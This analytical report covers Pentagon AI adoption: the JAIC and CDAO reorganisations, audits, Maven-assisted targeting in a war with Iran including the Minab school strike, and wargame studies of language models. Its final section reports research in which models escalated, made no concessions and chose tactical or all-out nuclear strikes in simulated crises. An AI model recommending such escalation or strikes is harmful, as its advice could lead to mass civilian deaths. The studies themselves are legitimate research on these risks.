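Supporters of speed can cite Maven as proof that a small team can field a tool in months if it has money, close access to users and freedom from the usual procurement rules. The record supports this, at least for a first version. Hegseth's pace-setting projects, which have single leaders and waivers, are far more like Maven than the JAIC.

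The record gives less support to the idea that rules were the main obstacle to AI. The JAIC also lacked labelled data, specialists and steady funding, which waiving rules could not have provided. Companies that had adopted AI throughout their organisations told RAND that doing so took a strong central office and long-term funding. Maven could do without these because it had a single task. Its errors also did little harm as long as an analyst only had to look at the screen again, so its early success does not show that minimally tested models are safe for choosing targets.

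Supporters of testing can point to the operators in Somalia who unplugged a tool that had reached them too soon. RAND also listed distrust as an obstacle to adoption, and considered it justified while the algorithms were so fragile. But a contractor working alongside the operators made the tool useful to them, and nothing suggests that a formal test did. A realistic test might have exposed the high error rate before deployment, but it might not have shown what the operators needed.

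The JAIC's record also does not show that a more careful approach is faster. It started with safer tasks and set up a testing team, yet most of its known products were prototypes or models whose results outsiders cannot judge. Maven's results are not much easier to judge, because its budget is classified and the Pentagon has refused journalists' requests for its records. Cukor's goal was to double or triple each analyst's output, which would have been a good measure of the first tool, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published output figures from before and after the tool was introduced.

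## What happened after the Joint AI Center was merged into a larger office

In December 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which would absorb the Joint AI Center and three other offices. The center had worked on AI without controlling the data that models learn from, and it had little power over the military services. Hicks wanted the new office to have more control over data and more power over the services. Since then, the office has had at least four chiefs, stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary, and changed its name.

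### Why the Pentagon merged the offices

Of the other three offices, the chief data officer's managed the department's data, the Defense Digital Service fixed software and security problems, and Advana gathered and analysed data. While data and AI belonged to different offices, a team that wanted to train a model had to negotiate for the data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National Defense* welcomed the merger in 2022 for this reason. It cited the company Govini's count of fifteen Pentagon departments and organisations that had worked on AI or related technology in fiscal 2021, often without coordinating. It also argued that the JAIC had tried to advise, fund research and build tools all at once, and had ended up with too little expertise to lead on either policy or algorithms.

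The article argued that, to succeed, the CDAO would need close relations with the services and combatant commands and would have to coordinate with the Pentagon's research organisations. It also warned that without a separate JAIC, later leaders might lose interest in AI. They have not lost interest, though there have been other problems.

Hicks's memo made the CDAO the department's senior official for "strengthening and integrating" data, AI and digital tools, and the office reported to her. But it lacked full authority over data from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, the law required the chief data officer to keep reporting through the chief information officer, so Hicks could only direct him to be "operationally aligned" with the CDAO.

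The office declared full operating capability on 1 June 2022, with Craig Martell as its first chief and nearly a dozen new senior leaders, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*. One of them, Joe Larson, had been deputy chief of Project Maven. Despite the declaration, the office did not expect to finish transferring staff and money until October.

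### Four chiefs and a lower place in the hierarchy

Radha Plumb succeeded Martell, followed by Douglas Matty. Matty left to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme. Cameron Stanley, who had led Project Maven and later worked for Amazon's cloud business, took over in January 2026. The office had four chiefs in less than four years, a high turnover for an organisation whose job was to get long-established services to change how they work.

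The CDAO was still settling basic questions in November 2024. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, recommended that the CDAO complete and publish a plan for working with the rest of the department, including ways to measure progress. It also recommended that the CDAO decide which existing guidance belonged in the department's AI policy. The Pentagon replied with a newly approved plan and said it was revising the guidance.

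Many senior leaders and technical staff left in 2025. *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) links the departures to President Trump's cuts to the federal workforce. The Pentagon does not seem to have published how many people left. By December, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was on what he called a "recruiting binge" to "rebuild talent". He and his team were setting aside time every week to call and interview candidates.

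In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO from under the deputy secretary to Michael's organisation. A defence official said the change would create "a powerful innovation engine" without adding reviews or bureaucracy, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. Some analysts feared that the department would sideline AI. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said the opposite had happened and that the office could now move "much more quickly", as Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported. This is an insider's opinion, and no published measure compares the office's speed before and after the move.

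The move probably made it easier for the office to work with the research organisations, since they now shared a boss. It may have made it harder for the office to influence the services, because the AI chief had one more official between him and the deputy secretary. How much that matters depends on Michael, who has pushed hard for AI. A less interested successor could leave the office with little influence.

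Michael also changed the office's purpose. Hicks had founded the CDAO largely to organise the department's own data, at a time when, Michael said, AI was not as widely available to consumers. With four large companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, he wanted the office to build closer relations with them and deliver their models, adapted to Pentagon needs.

The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the Pentagon renamed the office on 13 November 2026. Trump had ordered agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanley said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", but its programmes and contracts stayed the same.

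### What Congress's auditors found in October 2026

At the request of a Senate committee, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed how the Pentagon guides, carries out and oversees what it calls responsible AI. It published the review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI was based on an argument that today's supporters of testing also make, that people adopt a system sooner if they have grounds to trust it. The plan listed 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and training. The CDAO was to issue guidance and offer help, while the services and agencies found the staff and other resources to carry out their share. This left the CDAO in much the same position as the JAIC, advising organisations that controlled their own budgets.

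By February 2026 the Pentagon had 378 AI use cases, meaning specific situations in which it uses AI or plans to. GAO surveyed the officials responsible for ten of them, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the department's principles, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Identifying risks is not necessarily a bad sign, because the process is meant to find them before deployment.

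The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to help the people running such projects. GAO found that only three of the division's ten posts were filled in February 2026 and wrote that the department was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing", KJZZ reported. The shortage delayed further work that the CDAO had planned.

The division also ran a council where the services and agencies could discuss problems with responsible AI. According to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. During the gap, four of the organisations in the survey ran into problems that joint discussion could have eased. The organisations developing the AI felt the council's absence, although Hegseth might see a dormant committee as progress. He complained in January about "staffing and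 committee cycles" that take months or years.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out its members' duties and how often they meet, and that it address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report was published. It is harder to explain how the Pentagon could agree to address the shortage when it was unlikely to fill the vacancies, though it might give the work to other staff. NPR, the source of KJZZ's report, asked the Pentagon when the changes would come but received no answer.

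The Pentagon has acted on only some of the older advice. After a 2022 review, the CDAO created a process for checking annually whether the AI strategy needed updating, which satisfied GAO. But the Pentagon still has not settled which organisations are responsible for which parts of AI collaboration, or assigned responsibility and a deadline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering it to do both.

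### The pace-setting projects after July

Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects had missed their July deadline and that the department had said nothing about the projects' status. They had hoped the demonstrations would show small teams improving the technology quickly in conditions close to real operations. No public status report seems to have appeared by early December.

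The silence makes the claim hard to check because outsiders cannot easily tell a missed demonstration from a secret one, and there would be good reasons to keep projects for managing battles or turning intelligence into weapons secret. The claim also cannot fairly apply to all seven projects, since one of them, GenAI.mil, was already in wide use.

Enterprise Agents may also have made progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says the department created more than 100,000 AI agents in the first months of 2026. ARI does not connect them to the project, and the count does not show how many do useful work.

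AI spread through the Pentagon in 2026. By September, staff were using the Maven Smart System for logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). But Maven and GenAI.mil both existed before Hegseth issued the strategy. There is much less public evidence of progress on the projects he started with it.

### Computing power, data and skilled staff

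A model needs computing power every time someone uses it, as well as during training. An agent working through many steps can use far more than a chatbot answering one question. Stanley said in May that agents had processed 894 million tokens (words or parts of words) a day during the war with Iran, and that the load on the department's networks had quadrupled. In DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, he says his biggest fear was that computing capacity might not keep up with the troops' demand, where previously it had been the adversary.

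Stanley had a reason to stress the shortage, because the Pentagon was asking Congress for money to fix it. Still, officials who want to show quick success rarely admit to shortages. He had recently signed up eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to deploy AI on classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon had previously authorised only one supplier of frontier models on those networks. They write that it did not add testing facilities, staff or lawyers to match the increase.

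Bringing the Pentagon's data together remains expensive. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services, a large contractor, an $821 million order for work on its War Data Platform, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The work includes managing the data, connecting software tools to it and securing it. The order suggests that combining the data is harder than putting the data and AI offices under one chief. It doesn't prove that the 2022 merger failed, because any organisation of this size would have to keep paying for such work.

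Low pay makes the shortage of specialists worse. ARI's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It* describes a hypothetical data science graduate with two years' experience who could earn $145,000 at a mid-sized technology company or about $55,000 at the Pentagon. She also waits more than five weeks without an answer to her application. The example does not show how many people the pay gap deters. Hegseth told the services to use special pay and hiring powers, but ARI found that they had not publicly released any such programmes.

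The Pentagon also struggles to use the people it already has. Each service is building its own AI career track, and it is hard to move a specialist from the Army to a Navy post that needs one. The department has no full record of who is leaving or why. It still needs these specialists when it buys models from companies. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, officials at several federal agencies said they had trouble finding technical experts to judge contractors' proposals.

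### Too much control, or too little capacity?

Hegseth blames slow adoption mainly on too much control. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers had to go, but think the Pentagon now lacks the capacity to use what it buys. Removing rules should bring quick results if they were holding back tools that were otherwise ready, but if computing power, data or people were missing, it should help only the projects that already had them.

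The rapid growth of GenAI.mil fits the first explanation best. But the companies had already built the models, and the work was mostly paperwork, so the platform needed little of what the Pentagon lacked. The technology had also changed. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, about six months after the CDAO declared itself fully operational, so some of the slow adoption in the office's early years must have been due to the lack of a suitable product.

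A survey of Pentagon technology managers, reported in MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI* in October 2025, supports both sides. Asked why projects stall, 44% named poor planning for cybersecurity, 43% governance and compliance, and 39% lack of funding. Fewer than a quarter had scaled AI across their work, and 88% said their organisation was more likely to start a new pilot than expand an existing one. Starting a pilot takes less money and fewer approvals than expanding one, so this pattern fits either explanation. The managers also gave their own view of what delayed projects, which may differ from the actual cause.

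Only 27% of the organisations in the survey had an approved framework for governing AI. This complicates the argument about control, because a team can also lose months when no one has set the rules. In 2023 GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the military departments write guidance on buying AI, and they agreed. Clear guidance might speed up purchases even though it would add a rule.

The responsible-AI office is unlikely to have slowed AI development. Three people could not have held back 378 use cases, especially as their division mostly offered guidance and help. Less oversight also does not appear to have been enough to speed up development, since four organisations had problems during the months without council meetings that the meetings could have eased.

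The pace-setting projects appear to have been delayed even though Hegseth had given them single leaders and a board that could waive rules. This is evidence against control as the main cause, as is Stanley's computing shortage. Control probably explains much of the wait for office chatbots, while capacity probably explains more of the trouble with harder uses since January 2026 than control does. The second judgment is less certain because the board may have been slow to grant waivers, acts of Congress may have held up the projects, or seven months may have been too short for difficult work.

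The two causes can also be hard to separate in a single project. A team that waits nine months for a security approval will blame the rule, while the approving office may say it has too few reviewers. To tell which is right, an auditor would need to know how long the file sat in a queue and how long the review took. If the review took two weeks and the file spent the rest of the time waiting, hiring reviewers would help and abolishing the review might be unnecessary.

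The same dates for all 378 use cases would show how long each team waited for approval, data, computing time and staff. An auditor could then compare projects that received waivers with similar ones that did not. The leaders of the pace-setting projects must report monthly, so the Pentagon probably already knows what delayed each late demonstration.

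## What AI-assisted targeting has achieved and where it may have failed

The Maven Smart System is one of the few Pentagon AI projects to have moved from a prototype to a lasting programme. On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that it would become a programme of record, an approved purchase with its own place in the budget, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* US forces had used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A US missile also appears to have hit a primary school that day. There is good evidence that Maven makes targeting faster, but much less evidence about how often the targets are wrong.

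### From a sensor to a strike

If a drone films a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher, Maven puts the video on one map with satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages, so analysts don't have to switch between separate systems. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first leader, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend so long collecting such material that they had only about 3% of their time left to analyse it.

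The table follows the truck from there, using the accounts of CSIS and of Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*.

| Step | Image recognition | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the truck | Draws a yellow box around it and labels it | Can look for patterns across thousands of detections | Tells the system what to look for |
| Confirming the label | No further part | Can analyse related documents | Accepts or rejects the label |
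| Deciding whether to attack | No further part | Can answer questions and suggest courses of action | Judges whether the target is lawful and how urgent it is |
| Choosing a weapon | No further part | Can help with the plan | Picks from a ranked list of aircraft and artillery |
| Approving the strike | No further part | None reported | Gives the order through the chain of command |

A recommendation algorithm produces the ranked list by comparing how soon each aircraft or battery could strike, its distance and its fuel. People could do all of this without a language model, but probably more slowly. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

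Sean Batir, Maven's former technology chief at that agency, told Manson that language models could also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Analysts need much longer to check a theory about those intentions than to check a yellow box, which they can do by looking at the picture inside it.

The truck is also an easy case. Image recognition may be able to tell a truck from a tank, but a barracks and a school can look much alike from above. Officers rely on intelligence databases to tell them apart, and some entries may be years old. If the building is already on a list of planned targets, image recognition may play no part, and faster software would only get any error in the database to the commander sooner.

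### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed the Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco of CSET reported that about 20 people in the Corps's targeting cell had matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The older cell dealt with targets that could soon move or disappear, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history.

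This would be a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the "performance" on which the two cells matched could mean the number of targets, the time spent on each or the share that were correct. Probasco aimed to explain how the Corps had built the system, and left out operational details because the military was still using it. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched soldiers and developers at work during one exercise. These people knew the system best, but many had helped to build it.

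Exercises are also easier than war. Scarlet Dragon began with simple simulations and worked up to live fire against practice targets. In one exercise the Corps searched for training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The Corps also showed that it could complete the required review of sensitive targets within two hours. The organisers know where every vehicle is, which helps them score the software. But no families live among the targets, so such an exercise is a poor test of whether anyone would notice that a building had become a school.

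The figure of 20 also leaves out some people whose work the cell depended on. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and when soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they asked the developers to improve it. A fair comparison would count those developers, along with any similar support for the older cell.

Army leaders wanted to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people split the decisions equally, with only one person needed for each, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

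Gen. Erik Kurilla championed Maven at the Corps and continued to after he took over Central Command. In February 2024 the command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for US strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, puts the number of strikes at more than 85 and says this was the first time the US military had publicly made such a statement about individual strikes. Iraq's government said the strikes had hit its security forces and civilian sites. That could have happened even if the software had labelled everything correctly.

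### Counting targets in Iran

Most accounts of the Iran campaign include the figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but it doesn't always refer to the same thing. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000. The software's role is larger if it proposed the targets than if it matched aircraft to targets that planners had chosen years earlier.

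Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data, report 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, so the opening day was exceptional. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 13,000 targets after one month. The two totals may not measure the same thing, since a single target can take several strikes.

It is also hard to say how much faster this was than before. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100 targets a day. But Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests US forces hit several hundred targets a day then. Perhaps CSIS is comparing what a staff of a given size could process, and a much larger staff prepared the 2003 target list.

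According to Kane and Chaudhry, Manson's book gives an even higher figure of 5,000 targets in a single day. This may be how many the system can process, because the Pentagon's total for the whole campaign would allow for only two such days. The figure also equals 1,000 targets multiplied by the claimed fivefold gain from language models.

US and Israeli forces hit important targets quickly, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. O'Connor, citing Axios, writes that by July Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war so far supports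 Abou-Elias and Hartung's doubts about whether faster targeting wins wars.

In November 2026, Emil Michael played down AI's role in choosing targets. He said the military was still conservative about using AI to fight and relied more on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work than on AI to develop targets, Hindustan Times reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said of AI-generated targets.

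This conflicts with the reports about Claude and Maven, as did Michael's similar remark in June. He may have meant that people had drawn up most of the list before the war, and that the software mainly ranked the targets and matched them with weapons. In March his colleague Cameron Stanley said Maven combined information on enemy positions, found the unit best placed to strike and proposed attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley's description would fit Michael's account, but it does not rule out the reports about Claude and Maven. Even the satellite imagery that Michael contrasted with AI may have passed through image recognition first.

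Palantir gains from stories about how powerful its system is. Michael had a reason to stress human judgment, because the school strike was still under investigation when he spoke. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing how many targets were proposed by software and how many by people, but it has not done so.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to the Associated Press (2026). Most accounts call it a girls' primary school. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) published in October, House Democrats cited reports of 175 deaths, also including 120 children.

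The Trump administration has not publicly accepted responsibility. An official told NPR that by mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Central Command then appointed an investigator from outside its chain of command. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

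The school stood beside, or possibly within, a larger compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from as early as 2017. But The Yeshiva World writes that US military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. A Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, summarised by The Decoder, said an American analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but colleagues missed the note and the computer systems involved did not share information.

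If these reports are right, the mistake began with people and databases long before the war, but the reports do not establish what part AI played. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on unnamed sources and says the early speculation about AI was wrong. O'Connor writes that other media, citing US officials, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Hindustan Times says an AI targeting system was involved in planning the strike.

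An AI system can be involved in planning a strike without causing the error. Maven might have proposed the site because of an old database entry, which would mean the software turned an uncorrected mistake into a recommendation. Or it might only have matched a missile to a target that officers had already chosen, in which case the strike might have happened without AI. A third possibility is that Maven let planners work so fast that no one had time to notice the playground. Officials have published no finding that AI caused the strike.

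The law professor Rebecca Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she recalls a 2015 US strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan, two years before Project Maven began. Such cases show that armed forces can make terrible mistakes without AI. Even if she is right about blame, it remains unclear whether Maven made the mistake at issue here more likely.

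A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN then reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November, and seems not to have released them by early December.

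### How many minutes for each target?

With a fixed number of reviewers, more targets mean less time to check each one. Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock and each target needs one of them. This example is illustrative and does not describe how Central Command staffed its reviews. The reviewers would have a combined 28,800 minutes a day, which is about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets but only about six minutes for each of 5,000. If each target needed two reviewers, those times would be halved.

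Suppose that 1% of the proposed targets are wrong, so reviewers face 10 wrong targets a day at the lower volume and 50 at the higher one. If they catch eight out of ten when they have 29 minutes per target, they miss two a day. If they catch only half when they have six minutes, they miss 25. A fivefold increase in targets would then produce a more than twelvefold increase in missed mistakes.

A system with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes if it handles more targets. A staff that gets 2% of 1,000 targets wrong makes 20 errors, while a system that gets 1% of 5,000 wrong makes 50. Supporters of AI targeting can point out that the more accurate system would make fewer mistakes on a fixed list of targets, but the Pentagon values Maven partly because it lets a small staff handle more targets.

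The example applies only if review begins when the software proposes a target. But planners may have had years to examine a building on a prewar list, and the danger then is that nobody looks again. Six minutes could be enough for a reviewer to spot a playground in a recent satellite image if looking for one is part of the job.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

More time may not help a reviewer who trusts the machine too much. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of CSET studied this automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They asked participants to identify aircraft, gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and recorded whether they changed their answers.

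People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the researchers had made the adviser sound.

The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong, so the results can't show how often a trained officer would approve a bad target. But they suggest that a little familiarity with AI can be risky. Because training has lagged behind the use of GenAI.mil, many of the Pentagon's staff may now be familiar enough with AI to trust a model without knowing when to doubt it.

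The software's accuracy varies widely with conditions. Maven recognised objects with 60% accuracy, but this fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian quoted by Air Force Times, said automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. The Pentagon's figures are old, and CSIS says the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, but it gives no newer accuracy rate.

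The HalluLens benchmark for language models also includes short factual questions about real things. Models invented between 27% and 85% of their answers to these, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The benchmark dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. An analyst would usually give the model documents to work from. But the wide range is another reason to test a model separately for each use.

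None of these figures is the share of approved targets that turned out to be wrong. Calculating that share requires investigating what the strikes hit. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had checked. He said AI that copies existing practices can speed up such errors. He considers the lack of checks afterwards a bigger risk than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

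The Pentagon has fewer people to do that checking. Central Command's staff for preventing and investigating civilian harm has reportedly fallen from more than ten to one full-time employee, according to the House Democrats' letter. The letter also says the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, which Congress requires, has gone from more than 30 people to seven.

Central Command has given AI a larger role in checking targets since the school strike. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, The Yeshiva World reports. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether soldiers or civilians use a building. The command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

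These changes address the kind of mistake that reportedly led to the strike in Minab, and they support the argument that AI can help protect civilians, but they would not prevent every civilian death. On 1 September a strike in the town of Kuhestak killed five people at a wedding, and the Washington Post reported that one of six US weapons aimed at a nearby communications complex had missed. Maven also still cannot correct the military's official databases by itself. If it fails to flag an outdated entry, a hurried reviewer may take the lack of a warning to mean that someone has checked the building.

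## How language models behave in simulated crises, and the nuclear question

Leaders have already decided to fight by the time Maven proposes a target. A language model that helps military headquarters with planning could also influence that earlier decision by recommending a threat, a strike or waiting. Researchers can't stage a real crisis to find out what a model would recommend, so they put models into wargames.

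### How a model plays a wargame

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of eight invented countries, loosely based on real ones, over 14 simulated days. One language model played all eight, with a separate prompt for each. The prompt included the country's history and aims, a statement that its actions would have real consequences, and a list of 27 possible actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each day the model wrote a short private assessment for each country and picked up to three actions. A second model summarised the consequences, and this summary became part of the next day's prompts.

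The researchers scored each action by severity, with peace negotiations at −2 and a nuclear strike at 60, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). One nuclear strike therefore offsets 30 peace negotiations, so a single rare choice can raise a country's average score.

Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in wargames. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained on human preferences, so it is a poor guide to the products people use.

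In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues tested models and national security experts on a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

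In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave both sides nuclear weapons and much more freedom to act. Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

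The program also simulated accidents by giving each nuclear move a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that made the move knew the escalation was unintended.

In 21 games and 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions. Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

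Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets rather than on cities, in 95% of the games. This figure may be too high because it counts every move at or above a certain step on the escalation ladder, and two of the higher steps are threats to attack cities, which a side can make without firing anything. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, according to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war, but in some of the footnotes Payne describes GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war.

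GPT-5.2's behavior also changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and typically went no further than the forward deployment of tactical weapons. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and typically went as far as threatening cities. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it cautious. But Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because the games with deadlines included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government.

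The rules gave every player a reason to escalate. The side that made the more forceful move gained territory, a side with enough territory won the game, and deaths did not affect the score. The models also read in one scenario that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and in others that a country that backed down would lose its allies or its standing. This makes it less surprising that no model made concessions. But the rules did not force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over alliances, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

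### Experiments that found restraint

In Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models given geopolitical scenarios in English chose whether to negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. They described a crisis in a paragraph or so, named the country the model was advising, and asked it to pick one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They asked eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers, including some on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats far more often,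 in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier test of general diplomatic choices, found models more inclined to recommend escalation when advising the United States and Britain than when advising China and Russia. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling such differences bias, since some countries threaten early nuclear use as a matter of doctrine.

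For a staff officer, the more worrying result may be the models' inconsistency. All five answers to the same crisis question matched only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two headquarters could put the same question to the same model and get opposite advice, and neither would know unless they compared answers. Asking several times would expose the problem but not show which answer was right.

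*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested a single decision in which a nuclear-armed country faces a rival that can't retaliate, and launching guarantees victory. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to do its analysis in English and in 37% when told to do it in Japanese. Five of the nine models tested launched in most runs regardless of language.

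GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A series of moves against another nuclear power | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One of five responses to a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
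| Touchent | One move against a defenceless rival, in English | Launched in 100% of runs |

A percentage from any one of these experiments therefore describes how the model behaved in that setting, not how often it would use nuclear weapons in general.

### Can the right instructions solve the problem?

Elbaum and Panter, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think much of the alarm is premature. They reran the peaceful version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Prompting the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, and no country used nuclear weapons. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by 48%. Both changes are free and need no technical skill. Elbaum and Panter argue that officials will use these models anyway, so teaching officials such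 methods makes more sense than calling for restrictions.

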